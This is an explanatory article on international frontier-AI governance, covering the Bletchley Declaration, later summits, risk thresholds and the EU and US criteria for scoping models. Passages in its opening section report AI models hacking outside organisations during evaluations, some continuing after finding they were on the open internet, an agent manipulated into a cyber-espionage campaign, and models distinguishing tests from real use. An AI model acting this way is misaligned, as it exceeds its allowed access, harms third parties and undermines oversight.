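# International coordination on frontier AI risk: the Bletchley Declaration and the network of AI safety institutes

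## What is frontier AI, and why do states try to manage its risks together?

International coordination on frontier AI risk is the effort by governments to agree on the dangers of the most capable artificial intelligence systems and to reduce them together. It took its present form on 1 and 2 November 2023, when Britain hosted 27 other countries and the European Union at Bletchley Park. The UK government described the meeting as the first of its kind in *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) and published the delegates' joint statement as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Three more summits have followed, and several governments have founded AI safety institutes, public bodies that study and test advanced models. Almost all of this is voluntary. Developers mostly give government testers access to their models by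 agreement, and governments face no penalty for ignoring a summit text.

### The basic terms

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that has learned patterns from very large amounts of data and can do many kinds of work, from drafting a contract to writing software. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are among the best known. Frontier AI means the general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their day, along with the systems built on them. What counts as frontier AI changes as the technology improves, so a model that led the field at the time of Bletchley would be unremarkable now.

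A developer is a company or laboratory that trains frontier models. There are few developers, largely because these models are so expensive to build. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey that grew out of the Bletchley summit, puts the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The cost of the largest training runs has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020.

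An AI agent is a system that uses tools and takes actions, such as running code or browsing the web, to reach a goal with little or no human oversight. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine what the model does. Making them available helps researchers and smaller firms a good deal, but the developer cannot recall the model, and users can remove its protections more easily.

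An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are protections such as training a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, or monitoring how people use the model. Users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

### Three families of severe risk

Discussions of frontier AI risk usually divide it into misuse, malfunction and loss of control, but the categories vary. Bengio and colleagues count loss of control as a kind of malfunction, and their third category is "systemic" risk, such as damage to the labour market. Systemic risks have played a smaller part in government testing.

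Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign by a group that it assesses with high confidence to be Chinese and state-sponsored. The attackers manipulated Claude Code, the company's programming agent, into trying to break into roughly thirty targets around the world, and it succeeded in a few cases. Hackers had previously used AI for advice, but in this campaign the agent carried out much of the attack itself.

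Malfunction means that a system fails to do what its developer or user wanted, without anyone intending harm. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. One bad answer may hurt one patient, but malfunction could be a severe risk because many products in healthcare, finance and education now rely on a small number of models. A single fault can therefore affect all of these products at once.

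Loss of control is the most disputed of the three. It covers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. Some experts think this could end in human extinction. Others consider such outcomes implausible because they expect that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that existing systems could not yet cause a loss of control, though they were improving in the relevant skills. This judgement was based on research published before December 2025.

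Events in July 2026 made the scenario easier to picture. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and tools, during an evaluation, as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had broken into outside organisations, as ABC News (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*. The models were playing "capture the flag", an exercise in which the player hunts for secret information hidden on another network. Their instructions said the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm running the tests, had left the internet connection live. Older models kept hacking even after finding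 evidence that they were on the open internet, while the newest model involved stopped.

Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and much of the fault lay with the people who set up the test. This is far from a system that nobody can control. But none of the three victims had noticed the intrusion, and Anthropic went looking only because a competitor had come forward first.

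### Why governments would act together

The reason governments cite most readily for working together is that harm crosses borders. The campaign Anthropic detected involved an American product, attackers whom the company links to China, and victims in several parts of the world. No single government had authority over all of them. Strict rules in one country may also achieve little if a firm can move to a laxer one and keep serving the same customers.

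A second reason is that few countries host the leading developers. Bengio and colleagues reproduce a count in which the United States produced 64.5% of the notable models released in 2024 and China produced 24.2%. Use is far more widespread, with more than half the population in both the United Arab Emirates and Singapore having adopted general-purpose AI. A government without a leading developer in its country can regulate what its citizens and companies do with a model, but it has very little influence over how the developer trains and tests it. Guy Parmelin, the Swiss president, had this in mind in February 2026 when he urged smaller nations to "organise" so that a few major powers would not govern AI alone, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. By the same count, an arrangement without the United States and China would leave out most frontier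 development.

Competition is another reason for states to coordinate. A company that holds a model back for another month of testing may lose customers to one that does not, and governments that regard AI as a strategic asset can have similar worries about falling behind each other. Each might accept a slower pace if the rest slowed down too, but none wants to go first. Despite this pressure, several leading developers have adopted common safety measures without any law requiring it, though Bengio and colleagues found limited evidence on how well those measures work over time.

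The last, more practical reason is that few people know how to test a frontier model well, and many governments struggle to hire them. Testing is also getting harder, because laboratory results do not reliably predict how models behave in the world and models have become better at telling a test from real use. Developers also hold information about their training data and internal results that outsiders never see. Governments that pool staff and methods can avoid repeating each other's work and mistakes.

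Some of these reasons call for more cooperation than others. Two governments can share a testing method without agreeing on any rules. Mutual restraint requires far more cooperation, because each side has to trust, or be able to check, that the other is also holding back.

### The case against common rules

The simplest objection is that rules slow down a useful technology. AI already helps in healthcare and scientific research, and delaying a good product harms people even if nobody can identify them. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, argued at the New Delhi summit for as little bureaucracy and centralised control as possible, so that AI would spread faster. The United States explicitly rejected global governance of AI there, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* by the think tank IAPS.

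Governments also face a problem of timing, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If they act before they have enough evidence, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to harm. International rules probably make ineffective measures harder to undo, because a country can amend its own law alone but needs the other signatories' agreement to amend a treaty.

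Other critics worry that safety rules would favour some developers over others. A developer that can afford a frontier training run can pay for testing, documentation and security more easily than a start-up or a university can. Rules that assume a developer can monitor its users and withdraw a faulty model would also favour companies that keep their weights private, because companies that publish their weights would find such rules almost impossible to meet. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, made a related argument after OpenAI's models had broken into his company. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes him as saying that safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret" and that defenders everywhere need broad access to AI. Delangue was criticising secrecy rather than international agreements, and Hugging Face's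 business depends on openness, but his concern also applies to any arrangement in which a few firms and governments decide who may use the best models.

Diplomats object to common rules most often on grounds of sovereignty. Such rules limit what a country can decide for itself and leave less room to try different approaches, which matters when nobody yet knows which approach works. Negotiations among states with different priorities can also take years. But governments mean different things by sovereignty. In New Delhi, IAPS observed, India used "AI sovereignty" to mean building its own capability, France to mean independence from concentrated technological power, and the United States to mean that other countries would run American technology under local control. A country that imports all its frontier models could gain more control from having a say in joint rules than it would give up.

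These objections are strongest against uniform, binding rules adopted early and much weaker against shared testing or the exchange of incident reports. The argument for national experiments is also weaker where the harm would be irreversible, because one country's failed experiment could then hurt all the others.

### Declarations, commitments, laws and treaties

In a declaration, governments state what they believe and intend. It can set an agenda and give officials a reason to meet, but no court enforces it. In the Bletchley Declaration, a typical case, the signatories accepted that their policies might differ with national circumstances and legal systems.

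A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law or treaty enforces. Voluntary commitments on frontier AI come mainly from companies. At the Seoul summit in 2024, for instance, developers promised to define what level of risk would be intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. A company that breaks such a promise risks embarrassment and may lose some customers.

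A national law binds the people and companies within a state's jurisdiction, and the state can enforce it through courts and fines. The EU's AI Act fits this category, although the EU is a union of states. It applies to foreign developers that offer their models in Europe, but not to those that stay out of the European market. In practice the categories overlap. The EU also has a Code of Practice, which is not binding in itself but gives developers a way to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other developers have signed it, committing themselves to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office.

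A treaty binds the states that ratify it under international law, but they usually have to pass their own laws before it constrains companies. A treaty can also add verification, meaning that someone other than the state itself checks whether it has done what it promised. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested in New Delhi a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. But treaties commonly take years to negotiate, and the best models improve from month to month. None of the four summits so far has produced a treaty.

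### The summits

In February 2026, the Swiss government confirmed in *President Parmelin meets Indian Prime Minister Modi in New Delhi* that it would host the next meeting in Geneva. The dates were announced in July, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

| Summit | Date | Host | Main document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration |
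| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | Seoul Declaration |
| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
| New Delhi | 16–21 February 2026 | India | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact |
| Geneva | 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Switzerland | None yet |

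## What did countries agree at Bletchley Park?

On 1 November 2023, the first day of the summit, the governments at Bletchley Park endorsed a statement of just over a thousand words. They agreed that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm and that nobody fully understands what these models can do. They also agreed that countries should study the danger together, but they did not agree to test, delay or ban anything.

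### How Britain prepared the text

Britain circulated a draft about two weeks before the meeting. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) describes a version dated 16 October and a plan to settle the final wording by 25 October. Most delegates therefore probably came to Bletchley to endorse a text rather than negotiate one. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister who had called the summit, argued on 26 October that countries needed a shared understanding of the risks before they could tackle them together (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). His government had just published its own analysis of those risks, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies.

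The final text is milder than the draft in several places. The draft warned that AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". The governments settled on "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", where alignment means how closely a system's behaviour matches what people want from it. The new wording could describe an ordinary malfunction rather than a machine that pursues power. The draft also called frontier models' capabilities "dangerous", which the final text changed to "harmful" or "significant". The UK government's press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), still had "potentially dangerous", perhaps because nobody had updated it. The final text did keep "catastrophic", the word Sunak had pushed for.

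According to Milligan and Deutsch, the European Commission wanted a continuing process for collaboration on frontier AI and a text in line with the EU's AI legislation. Britain hoped for follow-up meetings every six months. The signatories of the final declaration say only that they look forward to meeting again in 2024.

### The text, part by part

The Bletchley Declaration begins with AI in general, describing its possible benefits for health, education, food security and clean energy, and then its risks in daily life. It lists human rights, fairness, privacy, bias and deceptive content among the matters that need attention, and calls all of them "critically important".

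The Bletchley Declaration defines frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that match or exceed the capabilities of "today's most advanced models". Read literally, "today" means November 2023, when GPT-4 was the standard example, so almost any model that a leading developer releases now would count. The usual definition avoids this problem by comparing models with the most advanced ones at the time, rather than those of a fixed date.

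The definition also covers "relevant specific narrow AI" with capabilities that could cause harm. A narrow system does one kind of task, such as designing molecules. There was good reason to include such systems, since a molecule-design tool might help somebody design a toxin. But the clause is hard to apply because the governments did not explain which narrow systems are relevant, and it is unclear how anyone would compare a molecule-design tool with a chatbot.

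The signatories trace the risks to deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control. They are "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and add that frontier systems may amplify other risks such as disinformation. Participants in a roundtable held the same day concluded that GPT-4 and similar models made it "slightly easier" for less skilled people to carry out cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons, according to *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the UK government's summaries of the first day's discussions. The participants expected the danger to grow as models improved and spread.

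In the declaration's best-known sentence, the governments said there was potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They gave no probability or date and did not specify what would count as catastrophic. They also left out human extinction, which Sunak had mentioned in his speech a week earlier while stressing that nobody needed to lose sleep over it. One commenter on *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the omission but found the wording slightly better than expected and graded it "maybe B+". The commenter was more impressed by the list of signatories.

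The governments affirm that developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful AI systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which includes testing and evaluation. No company signed the Declaration, so this is the governments' view of what developers ought to do. The governments also "encourage" developers and others to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and reduce harmful capabilities, but do not ask anyone to publish test results.

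The agenda near the end of the declaration has two parts. First, countries will identify the risks that concern all of them and build a shared scientific understanding of those risks, which they will keep up to date as capabilities increase. Second, each country will make its own "risk-based policies". The signatories say this work includes transparency by developers, evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing and more expertise inside government.

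### What the text leaves out

The Declaration sets no risk threshold, or level of capability or danger at which a government or developer must act. It also does not require testing. The signatories include testing in a developer's responsibility, but they do not specify who should test, which models, when, or what should happen if a model fails.

The Bletchley Declaration sets no deadlines, and the only date it gives is for the meeting in 2024. The governments created no secretariat and provided no staff or budget. They intended to work through "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives", a phrase that recurs throughout the text. Countries don't have to report on progress and face no penalty for doing nothing.

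The declaration's wording gives governments discretion even over what they promise to do. The phrases "where appropriate" and "as appropriate" appear a total of five times. The clearest example is the promise to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, where only the action is optional. A government could keep its commitments by funding some research and attending the next summit, without passing any law.

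Much of this was deliberate, at least on the British side. Sunak asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand, and said Britain would not rush to regulate. There was also no agreed way to measure danger. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, recalled that in the final closed session leaders and company chiefs were still discussing how to define thresholds and check that countries behaved reasonably. A text that settled those questions would have taken much longer to negotiate and probably had fewer signatories.

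### Who signed

The UK government lists 28 countries and the European Union.

| Region | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Africa | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Americas | Brazil, Canada, Chile, United States |
| Asia and Oceania | Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea |
| Europe | France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom, and the European Union |
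| Middle East | Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |

New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024. The original signatories account for most of the world's population and economy, as Scully (2023) told Parliament in *Update on the AI Safety Summit*. But only three African countries took part, and Russia did not sign.

The most important signatories were the United States and China, which together produce most of the world's notable models and were in a dispute over the technology. On 17 October, two weeks before the summit, the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. A day later, President Xi Jinping presented China's own Global AI Governance Initiative. *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (Chatham House, 2023) notes that the initiative opposed such barriers. It was an achievement in itself that Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary,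 and Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, then appeared on one stage and endorsed the same text.

The dispute was still evident in Wu's remarks. He said that all nations have the right to develop and use AI, an apparent reference to the chip controls, and defended the open release of models. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* also reports that the Chinese delegation wanted developing countries to have more of a say in AI governance.

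Experts disagreed about how much the joint signature meant. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said cooperation remained unlikely because the United States had declared "something close to economic war" on China (Henshall, 2023, *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*). He thought China might be participating partly to buy time for its own developers. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative replied with the example of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Washington and Moscow supported despite bad relations. The treaty shows that rivals can cooperate on a narrow common interest, but it is binding and backed by inspectors, and countries agreed to nothing comparable at Bletchley.

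### The dispute over inviting China

The argument in Britain over China's invitation began well before the summit. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, confirmed the invitation in September 2023, during a row over alleged spying in Parliament. HuffPost UK's *China invited to UK AI summit despite Commons spy row* quotes him as saying that Britain could not keep the public safe from AI if it excluded one of the leading AI nations. Iain Duncan Smith, a former leader of the governing Conservative Party, objected that China was a threat and did not belong to the free world.

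Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to ask him to cancel China's invitation. Forrest and Devlin (2023) reported in *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* that she argued Beijing treats AI as a means of state control and that no reasonable person would expect it to keep to anything agreed at the summit. She also pointed out that Britain was already removing Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, from its 5G network on security grounds. But Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who wanted a tougher China policy, called the invitation "broadly good news", though he saw a risk that China would learn what everyone else was doing and then go its own way.

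Truss's objection about consistency had some merit, since the government itself described China as an "epoch-defining" challenge. But Chatham House observed that the same policy allowed constructive relations where they served the global good. Her objection about broken promises hardly applied to the declaration, because it contains almost nothing a signatory could break. It would matter much more for a treaty that relied on China to limit its own developers.

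As a compromise, Britain included China without giving it equal standing. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had suggested that some sessions would be only for "like-minded countries". Wu's ministry said he still attended the senior meeting on 2 November, but Britain did not announce his attendance and he was not in the group photograph. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* reports that China did not back that day's agreement on testing models, and that the ministry declined to explain why. Cuéllar, who attended the summit, wrote a week later that China had also signed the testing commitment, but this seems to be a mistake.

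### What the chair's summary adds

Britain, as host, also published a chair's summary in its own name. The summary is much bolder than the Declaration, but the other governments did not have to approve each sentence, so it is better evidence of what people discussed than of what countries accepted.

The UK government recorded eight subjects for future summits. Several participants thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law. Some suggested that governments should, in certain circumstances, presume a model dangerous until its developer shows it is safe, so the model would have to pass "gates" before release. Others wanted governments to test models early in training or to limit how often a system may fail. Another proposal was an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure. The remaining subjects were open-source models, interference in elections and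 the fair distribution of AI's benefits.

The roundtable summaries go further. The group on loss of control, chaired by Singapore's minister Josephine Teo, judged that existing models posed no existential threat but that there was too little evidence to rule one out for future models. It raised the possibility of restricting or even pausing some frontier development. Another group, led by Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, concluded that company policies do not replace the need for governments to set standards and regulate. This conclusion is in tension with Sunak's reluctance to legislate, and the UK government noted that it was publishing the summaries as the summit's chair, not as a statement of its policy.

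### What came from the Declaration and what came beside it

The Declaration launched few initiatives. It gave governments a shared definition and a list of concerns, committed them to keep meeting, and expressed their support for an international network of scientific research on frontier AI safety. That phrase refers to research collaboration in general, not to the network of safety institutes, which came a year later. South Korea and France had agreed to host the next meetings by the time Britain published the text.

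The more concrete measures came from separate decisions, although ministers tended to present everything together.

| Measure | Date in 2023 | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | Announced 26 October | British government |
| Published safety policies | 27 October | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI |
| Plan for testing models before release | 2 November | A smaller group of governments, without China, and leading developers |
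| "State of the Science" report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio | 2 November | All countries attending |
| £80 million AI for Development programme | During the summit | Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others |

The scientific report has the closest connection to the Declaration because it was a way to carry out the first half of the agenda, although the Declaration does not mention it. The testing plan went beyond the Declaration and had fewer supporters. The United States had also acted alone on 30 October, when President Joe Biden issued an executive order that imposed a kind of legal duty the Declaration lacks. As Cuéllar noted, the order required certain companies to tell the government about training runs and test results for models that could threaten national security.

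### Criticism at the time

Many commentators found the outcome vague. Lowy Institute's *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit* called it a "jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes". A contributor to King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* complained that the governments had reminded companies of their responsibility without giving them a framework to follow. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, conceded in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that the texts lacked detail. He thought the word "summit" had raised false expectations of leaders arguing until 4 a.m. over a binding agreement. He saw Bletchley as more of a conference, and thought the alternative was no meeting rather than a better one. This is a fair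 defence of holding the event, but not of the vague text.

A second complaint was that the organisers cared too much about remote dangers. Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and experts, including Amnesty International and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), signed an open letter to Sunak. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, explained that they were concerned about harms already happening, such as an algorithm firing a worker or unfairly profiling a loan applicant. In *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, Wendy Hall of the University of Southampton and Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, praised the Declaration but suspected that vague long-term risks are easier for 27 countries to agree on than copyright or election disinformation (Hall and Ray, 2023).

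In *Secretary of State speech to AI fringe*, Donelan accepted that some risks were already causing harm while others might never materialise, and argued that doing nothing was the greatest risk. The chair's summary also records the view that work on the frontier does not exclude work on existing problems. That is true in principle, but officials have limited time. Martin, though a supporter of the summit, recalled that governments had once worried about a "Cyber 9/11" and paid too little attention to the flawed software behind everyday data theft. The Declaration lists bias, privacy and fairness, but its two-part agenda is explicitly for frontier risk, so the critics were right about where the governments meant to put their effort.

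The guest list also caused an argument. The TUC said that the organisers had denied unions and wider civil society proper representation. Hall and Ray found that participants from outside government came mostly from European and American institutions, which they blamed on invitations arriving a month or less before the event. British visas took three weeks on average, so a researcher in Nairobi or Manila had little chance of attending. The government pointed to the events it had supported beforehand, and some critics did attend. Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, for example, chaired the roundtable on risks to society and also signed a statement by civil society participants calling for enforceable rules, published in AI Now Institute's *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation*.

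Companies, by contrast, were well represented. The open letter's signatories objected that the firms building frontier systems were helping to shape the rules for them, and Sunak added to this concern by interviewing the entrepreneur Elon Musk on stage afterwards. Hall and Ray answered that no set of rules is likely to work without companies' support. Martin agreed that governments needed companies as partners but worried that new regulation could protect the incumbents from competition. Sunak and his critics both said that companies should not mark their own homework. Sunak's solution was a public institute that would test models with access granted by the developers, whereas the signatories of the AI Now Institute statement wanted the law to require testing, with regulators and researchers setting the terms of access.

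## How do states decide which models and risks are serious enough?

At Bletchley, governments agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, but not on how to identify a model capable of it. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers planned to develop common risk thresholds, but they had not done so by the following summit. The EU and the United States have since set their own criteria in quite different ways, while two international groups of scientists have tried to establish what the evidence supports.

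### What governments agreed in Seoul

Leaders and ministers adopted separate texts in Seoul, and the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reprints both. On 21 May the leaders of ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the EU endorsed the Seoul Declaration. They described safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals and supported the new safety institutes, but did not mention thresholds.

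The Seoul Ministerial Statement of 22 May goes further and had more supporters, 27 countries and the EU. Mexico and New Zealand signed it, but Brazil, China and Ireland, which had all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, did not. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* says China took part in that day's discussions in person but does not explain why it did not sign.

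The ministers accepted that governments have a role in identifying thresholds at which a frontier model's risks "would be severe without appropriate mitigations". A developer could still release a model that had crossed such a threshold if its safeguards were good enough. This probably made the text easier to sign, but it leaves open what counts as good enough.

The ministers named two capabilities that could pose severe risks. One is the ability to "meaningfully assist" non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, in making, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. The other is the ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for example by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. The ministers did not explain how much help counts as meaningful, or whether to compare the model with a search engine, a textbook or a trained chemist.

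Cyberattacks are a surprising omission, since the same governments had been "especially concerned" about cybersecurity six months earlier. The ministers meant the two capabilities only as examples. They also suggested judging a model by its safeguards, its likely uses and the number of people it reaches, so the same model might be a severe risk in one product and not in another.

### What became of the plan for shared thresholds

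The ministers planned to work with companies, academics and civil society on thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit of February 2025, less than nine months later. The UK government used firmer language in its press release, announcing that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that studies economic policy, did much of the follow-up work. Its *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* asked whether computing power was a suitable basis for thresholds and what requirements should apply to systems above them, and 45 people responded. The OECD also worked with outside researchers on a survey of experts, which 166 of the 379 people invited answered. *Survey on thresholds for advanced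 AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of both.

The survey distinguished four kinds of threshold:

- A risk threshold is a level of probability and severity of harm, such as a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an accident that kills a thousand people.
- A capability threshold pairs something a model can do with the safeguards that this ability calls for.
- A red line is an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards.
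- A training compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train the model.

Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (an average of 1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54). They strongly opposed letting companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and mildly opposed letting governments alone set them (−0.42).

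Answers varied most on whether some thresholds should depend on training compute. Participants from private companies leaned slightly against using compute to pick out systems for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while the other participants were in favour (0.79). Companies have an interest in opposing this because they would have to do the extra work, but they may also know better than most how weakly compute predicts danger. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked whether thresholds were a good idea, which may have suggested to participants that they were.

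On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, the OECD and the UK institute held a two-hour public session on thresholds. The OECD's programme, *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, cites the ambition from Seoul and lists speakers from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU AI Office and the nuclear sector. Much of the discussion was about whether AI could copy the way older industries set risk thresholds. The US aviation regulator, for instance, allows a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing.

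The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that participants doubted anyone could calculate such a figure for frontier AI. The systems keep changing, people use them for almost anything, and there are few past incidents. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when it began discussing thresholds. That is a fair point, but engineers can trace how a reactor might fail part by part, and nobody can yet do this for a large language model.

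The organisers ended the session with open questions rather than proposals: how to measure each kind of threshold, how to build consensus, and what should happen when a model crosses a threshold. Ministers in Seoul had set out to answer much the same questions. Schuett and colleagues published their full results in August 2025, six months after the Paris summit, which the results might have informed.

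### How different instruments pick out models

Governments have meanwhile adopted several definitions of the models that need special attention.

| Instrument | What brings a model into scope | Who decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | General-purpose capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models | Nobody in particular | No agreed way to rank models |
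| Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | Capabilities that could pose severe risks without safeguards | Governments, working with companies and others | No agreed thresholds |
| EU AI Act (2024) | A presumption for models that took more than 10^25 operations to train | The developer does the sum, and the European Commission can designate other models | Computation is a poor guide to danger |
| US Executive Order 14409 (2026) | Hacking ability above a classified threshold | The director of the National Security Agency | Outsiders cannot check it, and it ignores other risks |

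A relative definition like Bletchley's never needs updating, if "today" means the present day. But a model can leave the frontier without becoming any safer. A model that could help an amateur make a nerve agent would no longer be frontier AI once ten better models had come out, although it could still give the same help. Models are also difficult to rank because one that leads in mathematics may be mediocre at biology.

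### Working out the EU's compute rule

Under the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Developers of models above this threshold have extra legal duties. A developer can argue that its model does not belong in this group, and the European Commission can add models that fall below the threshold.

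A standard approximation gives the amount of computation:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are mostly the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, often a word or part of one. The 6 comes from training, where for each token the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter afterwards.

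Take two models that each learn from 10 trillion (10^13) tokens:

- With 300 billion parameters: 6 × (3 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^25, which is above the line.
- With 100 billion parameters: 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24, which is below it.

A model trained on 10 trillion tokens reaches the threshold at about 167 billion parameters. The developer of the smaller model could also cross it by training on about 17 trillion tokens instead. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump has since revoked, used the same kind of measure but set its main threshold at 10^26, which neither model would have reached.

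The main advantage of a compute threshold is that developers can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, when there is nothing to test yet. Regulators can also check the figure without judging how capable or dangerous the model is. In the OECD's consultation, 19 respondents mentioned that compute gives an early indication of a model's capabilities, but 25 called it an imperfect proxy for risk and 26 thought it should only complement other thresholds.

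### What the compute rule misses

The approximation covers a model's initial training, but Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from what developers do afterwards, such as refining the model for particular tasks. The EU also counts the computation developers use to improve a model before release, but this total doesn't show how much the model improved. A small amount of well-chosen training might add more dangerous ability than a large amount of training on ordinary text.

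A model can also use more computation when it answers, by working through intermediate steps before it responds. This has led to particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. A model that is unremarkable when it answers immediately may therefore be much more capable when it has an hour to work on a problem. Connecting a text-only model to a web browser and letting it run code can also make it more capable without changing the amount of computation used to train it.

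Training methods that use less computation can bring a model below the threshold without making it less capable. If a developer trained the 300-billion-parameter model above with half the computation, the total would fall to 9 × 10^24 operations. Many recent models also use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count in the formula. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion for each token would need 3 × 10^24 operations to train on the same 10 trillion tokens.

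The rule can also cover models that pose little danger, because it treats a clumsily trained model the same as an efficient one that used as much computing. As computing gets cheaper, more models will cross a fixed threshold. One respondent to the consultation warned that a threshold set too low would bring in too many models, while one set too high would be "decorative".

The compute rule is a reasonable way to decide which developers should have to provide test results, but it is a poor guide to which models are too dangerous to release. The experts in the survey broadly agreed that compute alone should never determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable.

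### The classified American threshold

The United States now measures one dangerous ability directly. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for assessing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They must also choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and the security of sensitive government networks, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Developers can then give the government early access to those models under a voluntary scheme.

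This approach avoids most of the problems with compute. A small model very good at breaking into computers would qualify, even if it was cheap to train. There is also a plausible reason to keep the tests secret. Attackers could learn from a published test what the government worries about, and developers could train their models to pass or fail the test.

Nobody outside the process can tell whether the threshold is sensible. Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the agency's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so no outside expert can catch mistakes. It proposes bringing in government-funded research centres that already work on classified projects, with officials keeping the final decision. This would help within the United States but do little for other governments, which cannot adopt or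 dispute a threshold they are not allowed to see.

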